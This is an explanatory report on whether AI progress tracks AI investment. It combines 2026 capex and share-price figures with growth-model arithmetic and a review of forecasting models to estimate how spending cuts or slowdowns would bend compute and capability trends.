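# Does AI progress follow AI investment? How changes in spending should affect compute and capability trends

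## Spending, compute and capability: the terms and the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much more capable as companies have rapidly increased spending on building them. Many forecasts of AI progress extend a roughly straight line through past computing power or capability, plotted over time on a logarithmic scale. Money paid for a good part of that past growth. A forecaster who extends the line therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that spending will keep growing at roughly its past rate or that progress does not depend on it very much.

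Neither assumption is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They gave shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown, and AI systems speeding up AI research as a possible cause of acceleration. A large change in spending could speed up or slow down progress, and the size of the effect depends on several steps between a company's budget and a finished model.

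### From money to capability

The chain starts with hardware, which includes specialised chips and the buildings, networks and power supply they need. Price-performance is how much computing power a dollar of hardware buys. It improves as manufacturers design better chips, and it can worsen when parts run short. When Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in 2026, it cited "expectations for higher component pricing", according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Some of the extra money would buy the same chips and memory at a higher price.

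Developers divide the resulting computing power, or compute, among several uses. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Experimental compute is the computing power used to test ideas, as distinct from final training runs and serving customers. Inference compute is used to serve customers, which brings in the revenue. The split can change even if the total does not. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, an opinion piece (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026), argues that a slower build-out would lead developers to spend less on training and shift compute towards inference. If so, training compute would slow by more than total spending. But a developer afraid of falling behind its rivals might instead protect its training runs first, so predicting the direction of the effect requires guessing at business strategy.

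Researchers find better methods by designing and running experiments. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance with current methods. A technique that reaches the same test score with a third of the compute triples it. Economists describe how research leads to discoveries with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from research inputs (here, people and experimental compute) and from how much researchers have already found. The strength of each input is measured by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. If one per cent more experimental compute sped up discovery by half a per cent, the elasticity would be 0.5. Spending therefore affects capability through both bigger training runs and faster discovery, and the effect through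 discovery is much harder to observe.

Effective compute puts the two together. It equals training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

A developer that uses ten times the training compute of the base year, with methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. Bengio and colleagues report that more compute for initial training still improves models, but that improvements come increasingly from techniques developers apply afterward, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. That additional computing power raises capability during use, but the formula leaves it out because it isn't part of training compute.

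Lead time is the delay between deciding to spend and having the computing power in use. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports an analysis by the credit-rating agency Moody's, which found that buyers had already booked nearly all the memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028. Moody's also found that connecting to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Raising or cutting a budget today may therefore not affect the compute available next year.

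### Reading a trend line

Two measures of capability matter most here. The first is the time horizon, estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent (or 80 per cent, for a stricter version). A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

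Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A statistical procedure estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. ECI points don't correspond to an everyday unit such as minutes.

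On a logarithmic axis, each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same factor, such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage every year therefore appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the growth rate. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, which is at least a tripling. As an illustration, if that figure tripled each year for three more years, half an hour would become 13.5 hours. If it doubled each year instead, it would reach 4 hours. Both paths would be straight lines on the chart, but the second would be less steep.

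A bend is a lasting change in the slope of a trend, measured on a logarithmic scale for compute and time horizon. For the ECI, which Epoch plots on a linear scale, a bend is a lasting change in the points gained per year. One disappointing model or a launch delayed by a few months is not a bend if later results return to the old trend line.

### What counts as investment

Investment here means money spent on AI development and the hardware it needs. Journalists use the word for several quantities, which can move in opposite directions.

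A share price is what buyers will pay for a piece of a company, which depends on the profits they expect. It is not a measure of investment. When a company's shares fall by a tenth, the company still has the same data centres and chips. The fall affects spending only if it changes what managers choose to build or what it costs them to raise money.

Capital expenditure (capex) is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. It is the easiest measure to follow, because listed companies report it each quarter, but it is broad. The largest spenders, often called hyperscalers, use their data centres differently. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power to other firms, while Meta has no such business and uses AI to rank content and target advertisements, according to International Business Times. Capex also misses some AI spending, because companies book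 rent for cloud capacity as a running cost. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, expects its use of other firms' cloud capacity to reduce its profit margins. Moody's counted about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

A developer's compute spending is what a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic pays for computing power, much of it rented. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. These are promises to pay over several years, and they overlap with capex. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, so adding OpenAI's payments to Oracle's construction budget counts the same chips twice.

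The cost of one training run is the narrowest measure. It covers the chip time and energy used to train a single model and, in some estimates, the staff and experiments behind it. It is the measure most directly tied to training compute, but developers seldom publish it. Capex could double while the cost of the largest run stayed the same, if the new capacity went to serving customers or training a larger number of smaller models.

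### Spending and share prices in autumn 2026

Spending by the largest US technology companies rose steeply in the third quarter of 2026, but the growth rate depends on how spending is defined. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) cites analysts' figures showing that the four largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, put about $207 billion into capex, up 83 per cent from $113 billion a year before. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle, counts only spending on property and equipment in company filings, and gets $230.4 billion, up 118 per cent from $105.8 billion. Its 2025 total for five companies is lower than the other total for four, so the two counts must define spending differently.

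Annual totals need the same care. The four companies' forecasts for 2026, collected by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, add up to as much as $740 billion. A tally by the data provider Fiscal.ai, published by a German investment site in *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*, gives $357.5 billion for 2025 and $679.2 billion for 2026. It seems to use a narrower measure of Microsoft's spending, so both totals are probably too low. The research firm TrendForce expects capex at nine US and Chinese companies to rise by 106 per cent in 2026 and 60 per cent in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

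| Count | Companies | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal.ai, in *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $357.5bn | $679bn | – |
| Company forecasts, in Quiroz-Gutierrez | the same four | – | up to $740bn | – |
| Moody's, in Key4biz | the four, Oracle, CoreWeave | – | over $800bn | possibly over $1,000bn |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | nine US and Chinese firms | about $465bn (implied) | $957bn | over $1,500bn |

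Most figures for 2027 come from analysts. Alphabet has not given a figure, but its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said "We continue to expect our capex to increase significantly in 2027", as quoted in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*.

Share prices, however, fell. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after reporting their results at the end of October, and Alphabet alone fell 13 per cent. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that by midday on 5 November the Nasdaq, an exchange heavy with technology companies, was down 5.2 per cent and the chip-maker Nvidia was down 8 per cent. Prices had partly recovered by early December. They then fell again on a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled about 20 per cent below its internal target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI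 misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

Local votes against data centres added to the alarm. According to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November and backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. Oreskovic links the fall in shares on 5 November to the election. MacCarthy and Klaus dispute that, because AI shares had already been dropping for weeks on doubts about revenue. The timing supports them at least for the October falls, which came before the vote.

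The votes have had little effect on construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. The larger effect would come later. Dan Ives, a technology analyst whom Oreskovic quotes, expects at least 10 per cent of planned AI data centres in the US to be dropped. He still expects capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, but to grow clearly more slowly into 2028.

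On the figures available in early December 2026, share prices have fallen but reported capex has risen. The four companies' guidance for the fourth quarter was $232 billion, up again from the third. International Business Times, citing CNBC, reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast from about $190 billion, and Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the current forecast at roughly $170 billion. A cut of that size is less than 3 per cent of the four-company total. But the latest reported quarter ended on 30 September, before the market fell, so the accounts cannot yet show how managers responded.

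There are reasons to expect some response. Of the four, only Microsoft still generated more cash than it spent in the third quarter. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, and lower share prices make that money more expensive to raise. Financing costs have risen sharply for weaker borrowers. The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached almost 18 per cent in late November, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. OpenAI is seeking $20 billion from investors after first aiming for $30 billion or more, though it ended the third quarter with over $130 billion on its balance sheet. In a November Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months.

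Spending can rise by more dollars each year while its percentage growth slows. On TrendForce's figures, capex grows by about $490 billion in 2026 and by at least $540 billion in 2027, but the growth rate falls from 106% to about 60%. On a logarithmic chart, the line becomes about a third less steep.

### The two questions

Should a large, lasting change in spending alter the trend in compute and capability, and by how much? The answer depends partly on whether the amount spent changes once and then grows at its old rate (a level shift) or the yearly growth rate itself changes lastingly (a growth change). It also depends on how much of past progress came from spending rather than from cheaper hardware and better methods, and on how far better methods themselves depend on compute.

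The other question is how far to adjust a capability forecast when spending falls but no slowdown has yet appeared in the data. Lead times, shifts between training and inference, and the irregular timing of discoveries all loosen the link between spending and progress. If the link is loose, a steady capability trend during a spending slump is weak evidence that spending does not matter.

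## The theory: how much a change in spending should bend the trend

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a few equations to describe how compute leads to capability, including one that economists first wrote to explain the growth of countries. In this model, the slope of the capability trend is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so the slope depends on how fast spending grows and hardly at all on how large it is.

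### From dollars to compute

The compute a developer uses in a year equals the money it spends on compute multiplied by price-performance, the amount of computing power a dollar buys. If a developer's spending grows 2.5 times a year and price-performance grows 1.4 times a year, its compute grows 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 times a year.

Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is about 0.92 and that of 1.4 about 0.34, and before rounding they add up to 1.25, the logarithm of 3.5:

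growth of compute = growth of spending + growth of price-performance

"Growth" in the equations below means this logarithm, because it is the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. In the example, spending accounts for about 73 per cent of the slope and cheaper computing for the other 27 per cent.

The example's round numbers are fairly close to recent figures. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI compute grew by a factor of more than 2.4 in both 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity at least tripled each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the last decade.

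Spending here means the cost of the compute a developer uses in a given year, as if it rented all of it. A change in capex affects compute more slowly, because chips bought in earlier years are still running. If a company halved its capex and then let it grow at the old rate, its stock of computing power would be about 64 per cent of what it would otherwise have been after one year and 54 per cent after two, ignoring retired chips.

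### How better methods depend on compute

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a country with twice as many researchers would grow faster for ever. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. He proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on such things as how fast the population grows. Whitfill and colleagues apply his idea production function to AI:

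dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, E is experimental compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery. Doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

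Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise the top of the fraction, and past discoveries raise the bottom, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Efficiency grows steadily only when top and bottom rise at the same pace, which requires λ × growth of E to equal β × growth of A. In the long run, then:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

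The example from here on sets λ and β both to 1, so efficiency also grows 3.5 times a year. A ratio of 1 is a reasonable starting point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far AI systems could speed up their own development, reaches the same ratio in a rough calibration that assumes efficiency and research inputs both triple each year.

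The effect of a spending change depends heavily on β being greater than zero. If β were zero, the growth rate of efficiency would depend on the amount of experimental compute, and halving that amount would make the efficiency trend permanently flatter. With λ at 1, the 3.5-fold annual growth in experimental compute would also have multiplied the growth rate of efficiency by 3.5 every year. *From AGI to ASI* instead describes efficiency as improving at a steady exponential rate over the last decade.

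A steady rate doesn't prove that compute caused the improvement, though. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three possible sources of better algorithms: theoretical insights that need little hardware, methods that only work at large scale, and experiments that use a lot of compute. Progress from the last two would follow hardware, which would explain why software gains have roughly matched hardware gains in fields as different as chess engines and programs for solving logic problems. The essay calls this conclusion speculative, and it is the weakest step in the derivation.

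### From effective compute to capability

The last step assumes a power law, meaning that multiplying effective compute by ten always multiplies capability by the same factor, whatever the starting point. For the time horizon:

time horizon ∝ (A × C)^γ

C is training compute and γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. With γ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effective compute gives a tenfold longer horizon. Taking logarithms, and assuming that training and experimental compute both grow in step with the total:

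growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

In the example this comes to 0.5 × 2 × 1.25 = 1.25, so the horizon also grows 3.5-fold a year and doubles every 6.6 months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and note that OpenAI's compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate.

The ECI is already on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the same reasoning gives its growth in points per year. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of roughly 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Effective compute in the example grows by a factor of 12.25 each year, which would add about 16 points a year.

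Why believe in a power law? Whitfill and colleagues reason that compute and the time horizon both followed roughly straight lines from 2019 to 2025, and within their model that can only happen if γ is constant. They also found it roughly constant within two families of models. A forecaster doesn't need the exact value. When compute growth changes, γ and λ/β multiply the old slope and the new one alike, so they cancel:

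new slope / old slope = new compute growth / old compute growth

### A one-off change in the amount

Suppose spending halves overnight and then grows 2.5 times a year as before. Compute, which grows 3.5 times a year, then follows its old path with a delay equal to its doubling time, ln 2 / ln 3.5 = 0.55 years, or about 6.6 months. A tenfold cut delays it by ln 10 / ln 3.5 = 1.84 years, or about 22 months. A doubling of spending brings it forward by 6.6 months. In each case, the capability trend eventually returns to its old slope.

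Smaller cuts would barely delay the trend. If the data-centre cancellations that Dan Ives expects left total compute 10 per cent lower and growth then resumed, the delay would be one month. A 3 per cent cut, slightly more than Microsoft's reduction as a share of the four largest spenders' total, would cause a delay of nine days. Nobody could detect a delay that short on a chart where new models appear every few weeks or months.

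### A lasting change in the growth rate

Slower growth in spending works like a new cut every year. If spending grows 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5, it will be half what it would have been after 16 months and a tenth after four and a half years. Compute then grows 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times a year instead of 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5, so the slope of its trend on a log scale is ln 2.1 / ln 3.5, or 59 per cent, of the old one.

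The table applies the same arithmetic to other paths. Its last column starts from a two-hour time horizon and accounts for research adjusting gradually, as described below.

| Spending | Compute growth per year | Final slope, old = 100% | Final doubling time of the horizon | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4x a year | 5.6x | 137% | 4.8 months | about 1,680 hours |
| Grows 2.5x a year (old path) | 3.5x | 100% | 6.6 months | 300 hours |
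| Halves once, then grows 2.5x | 3.5x | 100% | 6.6 months | about 150 hours |
| Falls tenfold once, then grows 2.5x | 3.5x | 100% | 6.6 months | about 31 hours |
| Grows 1.5x a year | 2.1x | 59% | 11 months | about 50 hours |
| Stays flat | 1.4x | 27% | 25 months | about 13 hours |

The path with 1.5x growth stays ahead of the path with the tenfold cut for about five years, then falls further and further behind because it grows more slowly.

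The table also shows why moderate and extreme changes look so different on a chart. A logarithmic scale compresses differences in amount, so a tenfold cut delays the trend only 3.3 times as long as a halving. A moderate change in growth is also hard to see. If spending growth fell from 2.5x to 2x a year, the slope would drop to 82 per cent of its old value, and spending would be only a fifth below the old path after the first year. But if spending stayed flat, almost three quarters of the slope would disappear, leaving only the part that comes from cheaper computing.

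TrendForce's capex forecast for 2027 falls in the moderate range, with the spending line about a third less steep than in 2026. If price-performance kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year and compute followed capex, the compute line would be only about a quarter less steep.

To stay on the example's old path, a developer or an industry that spends $100 billion this year must spend $250 billion next year and $9.8 trillion five years from now. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) compares this requirement to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay where she is. Research effort must keep growing at its historical rate for knowledge to grow steadily. If spending stays constant, progress slows, however large the amount. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that AI investment will "run out of GDP" among the reasons to doubt an acceleration.

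The 27 per cent figure for flat spending is based on hardware continuing to improve at the old rate. It may improve more slowly, because chip-makers pay for much of their research out of sales. If price-performance growth fell to 1.2x a year, the slope would drop to about 15 per cent. In the short run, the slope could instead be higher than 27 per cent. Buyers are now competing for scarce memory and chips, so weaker demand might lower prices and let each dollar buy more.

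### How quickly the bend appears

When spending growth slows, the capability trend takes time to reach its final slope. Training compute starts growing more slowly right away, but researchers still have all the experimental compute built up before the slowdown. So they keep finding improvements quickly at first, then more slowly as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Jones's equation gives the speed of this adjustment. The growth rate of A itself changes, in proportional terms, at the rate λ × growth of E − β × growth of A. Close to the new path, the remaining gap in the growth rate therefore halves every

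ln 2 / (λ × growth of E)

years. With λ at 1 and compute growing at the old 3.5x a year, this half-life is about 7 months. It is 11 months if spending grows 1.5x a year, and about 2 years if spending is flat. If λ were 0.5, each of these times would double. The more extreme the slowdown, the more slowly research settles down afterwards.

That formula holds only near the end of the adjustment. A sudden stop in spending growth starts a long way from the new path, and there the gap closes faster. Jones derives an exact expression for the first half of the adjustment, and with the example's numbers it gives about 8.5 months for flat spending. The rest takes much longer. As a share of the old slope, the capability trend would run as follows:

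| Spending growth | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 119% | 133% | 137% | 137% |
| 1.5x a year | 80% | 66% | 62% | 59% |
| Flat | 63% | 42% | 35% | 27% |

One year into a period of flat spending, the slope would be 42 per cent of its old value. A forecaster could easily mistake that for the new trend, but the slope would still fall by another third. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment because compute is growing so fast that the half-life is "on the order of months". That is fair for moderate slowdowns, but flat spending stretches the adjustment over several years. This is still quick compared with whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year and Jones's half-lives range from 4 years to about 200.

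These times start when compute growth actually changes. The lead times for building data centres come on top.

Developers can also hide a slump for a while by moving compute from experiments to training. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs. A developer with that split and flat spending could keep its training runs growing 3.5 times a year for at most two and a half years, at which point no compute would be left for experiments. Its new models would seem to be on trend for part of that period, even though the search for better methods was already short of compute.

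### Researchers as a second input

The basic model leaves out researchers. If discoveries also depend on how many researchers there are, a fall in compute growth should matter less, because hiring can continue. Whitfill and colleagues test this by giving researchers about two-thirds of the weight in discovery and assuming that OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the basic model.

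The difference is larger for an extreme slowdown. With the same weight and hiring rate, if spending on compute stays flat, the slope in the example falls to 38 per cent of its old value instead of 27. But a company that has stopped increasing its compute budget is unlikely to keep expanding its staff by 60 per cent a year. If hiring stopped too, the slope would fall to about 23 per cent of its old value, because staff growth had supplied part of the old slope.

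This version also assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. If researchers cannot learn much without running experiments, new staff would spend their time waiting for chips, and the result would move back towards the basic model. At the other extreme, theoretical insight alone might keep efficiency improving at its old pace, however much compute researchers had. Flat spending would then leave 63 per cent of the slope. Predictions for flat spending therefore differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much discovery needs compute. The basic model also predicts 63 per cent for the first moment of a slowdown, so early data can't show which assumption is right.

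### Falling returns to compute

A power law that held over the past few years may not hold over the next few. If γ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 as models grew, every slope in the table would drop by a fifth, including the one for unchanged spending growth. A forecaster who saw the trend slow during a spending slump might then blame the slump for a slowdown that would have happened anyway. Falling returns also make a slowdown in compute delay capability gains more, because each further gain needs a bigger multiple of compute. Whitfill and colleagues found some levelling off at the top of their data, and allowing for it lengthened their projected delays.

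Better methods may also need large scale to be of any use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most measured efficiency gains, because some innovations save much more at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which efficiency counts only up to the level that training compute can exploit:

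capability = min(A, C) × C

If methods are already ahead of compute, capability is C². A slowdown in compute then has its full effect on capability immediately, because further discoveries cannot help until the hardware catches up. Flat spending would immediately cut the example's slope to 27 per cent, and if compute stopped growing, so would capability. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that new methods could get around this limit. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute were scarce, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well on small ones.

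### When AI systems do the research

The derivation treats experimental compute as the only thing that limits discovery. AI systems that can do research add a feedback loop, because better methods let the same chips do more research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the amount of AI research labour as compute multiplied by efficiency. Putting that in place of E changes Jones's equation to

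dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β) × compute^λ

If λ is smaller than β, long-run efficiency growth is λ/(β − λ) times compute growth. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, this multiplier doubles from 0.5 to 1. Progress still needs growing compute, and a change in spending growth affects efficiency more than before.

If λ is greater than β, efficiency growth accelerates even with a fixed amount of hardware, and in the equation efficiency reaches infinity in finite time. Physical limits would prevent that, but for some period the capability trend would bend upwards while spending stayed flat. If λ equals β, fixed compute gives steady efficiency growth at a rate that depends on the amount of compute. A one-off cut would then slow growth permanently, which the original model rules out. The example sets both exponents to 1, so this case applies to it if AI labour is the only research input.

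In a related model, Jones finds that growth can explode before research is fully automated. The explosion begins once the automated share of research tasks reaches β, so automating two-thirds of tasks would be enough if β were two-thirds. He doubts that the model is complete, because computers, lasers and laboratory instruments have automated parts of research for a century without raising US growth.

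Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close AI is to such an acceleration. On their calibration, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a gain of 16 ECI points since early 2025. That is roughly 9 per cent a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, so progress would still depend partly on spending.

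*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency from gains in capability, which most models of this loop do not. Greater efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability makes each of them better. Halving compute would halve the number of AI researchers but not change their ability, so a model that counts only their number could overstate the damage to research.

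### Capability that attracts investment

Capability also affects spending, which economists call reverse causation. A better model brings in revenue and persuades investors to pay for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, so even a promise of better models can raise spending. Wachter uses current AI investment to infer how much productivity growth investors expect. If the last dollar invested only just breaks even, current investment implies that productivity will rise by a factor of about 2.7 in the near term.

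Better algorithms can attract money in the same way. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable ones, many commentators expected spending on chips to fall. An essay from Epoch AI argued that it would rise, for two reasons. A more efficient method makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model. Cheaper AI services also find more uses, especially where they can replace human labour. Compute spending had already grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. As a counterexample, the essay cites spending on computing equipment, which rose to about 1 per cent of GDP by 2000, but its share fell after the dot-com crash once many buyers had what they needed.

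Reverse causation can mislead a forecaster who compares the trends in spending and capability. Suppose a new method doubles algorithmic efficiency, and investors respond by doubling their spending the next year. Capability and spending would rise together, but the method would have improved capability even without the extra money. An estimate based on the two trends would therefore overstate the effect of spending.

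The feedback can also make a small cut larger. Suppose investors withhold a further 0.3 per cent of spending for every 1 per cent by which capability falls short of its old path. In the example, where the time horizon eventually changes in proportion to spending, a 10 per cent cut grows to about 14 per cent and the delay grows from 1 month to 1.4. If investors withheld a further 1 per cent or more, the cut would keep growing and a level shift would become a growth change. Investors have regular chances to react this way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will pay for expansion in steps of about tenfold and check the returns on each step before paying for the next.

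How to interpret a slowdown after a spending cut therefore depends on why spending was cut. When voters ban a data centre over its noise or electricity use, their decision has little to do with how good the next model will be, so any later slowdown is fairly good evidence that compute matters. When investors pull back because OpenAI's revenue has fallen short, they may be reacting to models that were already improving more slowly than they had hoped.

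## Forecasting models and what they assume about spending

Forecasters have built several models of AI progress, and a cut in spending changes the models' predictions by very different amounts. Most of the difference comes from whether the forecaster assumes that improvements in methods depend on compute or arrive at a fixed pace.

One way to compare the models is to halve the slope of compute growth on a logarithmic chart in each. In the example used so far, compute would then grow about 1.9x a year instead of 3.5x. If hardware kept improving by 1.4x a year, this would require spending growth to drop from 2.5x to about 1.3x a year.

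### Extrapolation on calendar time

METR's own forecast extends a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon against model release date. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. If it was two hours in mid-2025, a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) is 6.4 doublings away and would arrive in spring 2029.

A trend extrapolation uses the date as its only input, so its forecast stays the same whether spending triples or stops growing. The past slope partly reflects past growth in spending, but the method doesn't separate that effect from others. A forecaster using this method can only wait for the trend to change and then fit a new line.

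*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a forecasting model from the research group AI Futures Project, lists several factors this method leaves out. Limits on chips, money, energy and recruitment may slow the growth of compute and staff, which would slow the trend, while AI systems that speed up research would accelerate it. The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, because a system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

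The choice of period also matters a great deal. The AI Futures Project reports a doubling time of about four months since 2024. At that rate, the one-month horizon in the example would arrive in August 2027, more than a year and a half earlier.

### Models with a fixed pace of algorithmic progress

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report gave spending an explicit role. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much, based on hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and how much someone would be willing to spend on one training run. Her median date was 2050.

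In Ajeya Cotra's model, algorithms and hardware both improve at steady exponential rates, as Tom Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). Spending therefore affects the date of transformative AI only through the size of the training run. If spending halved once and then grew at its old rate, transformative AI would arrive 3.3 months later in a model of this type with the example's growth rates. The delay would be twice as long in a model where research also depends on compute.

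Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) has the same structure but a different target. It estimates how much compute a developer would need to train a model whose scientific writing a human judge could not reliably tell from an expert's. Each simulation draws values for spending, hardware, algorithms and the compute requirement from probability distributions. Transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

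algorithmic efficiency × spending × computing power per dollar > compute requirement

The default settings put the median at 2029, with a 57 per cent chance by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050.

In Epoch AI's model, spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by 146 to 246 per cent a year, roughly tripling each year. Growth slows as spending approaches a limit of between 0.0137 and 1.46 per cent of world output. The middle of that range is about $165 billion, which spending would reach around 2030 if it tripled each year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the world economy, about 2 per cent a year. The model therefore includes a severe slowdown in spending, but its median date for transformative AI falls just before that slowdown. In simulations that have not reached transformative AI by then, further progress has to come mostly from better hardware and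 algorithms, which helps explain why the 90th percentile is as late as 2084.

Epoch AI's estimate of spending growth depends on which training runs it counts. Until October 2023 it used about 1.6x a year, based on the very largest runs. It then switched to about 3x, based on all the significant runs in its data. Assuming faster spending growth makes more of the trend depend on spending. If hardware improves 1.4x a year, halving compute growth would leave effective compute growing at about 75 per cent of its old rate with the earlier settings and about two-thirds with the later ones.

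### Models in which research needs a budget

Davidson's main change to Cotra's approach was to make research progress depend on spending. His report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses an idea production function to predict how spending on software and hardware research leads to progress in each. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical summary, combines Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation, so AI systems in the model gradually take over research tasks as well.

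In Davidson's model, the effect of a spending slowdown depends on which budget shrinks. If developers build fewer data centres but keep increasing their research budgets as before, software keeps improving and the slowdown affects only training runs. If growth in research budgets slows in the same proportion, software growth eventually does too. Davidson assumes that spending rises faster once enough companies recognise what AI is worth, but he doesn't model why they invest, so anyone studying a slump has to enter it manually.

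When Davidson's model was released, its central forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, was about 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) goes further and makes investment an outcome of the model. Investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more investment. The model assumes a planner who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make households as well off as possible over time. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that, under these assumptions, investment in computing could exceed 10 per cent of world output, about 50 times the level at the time.

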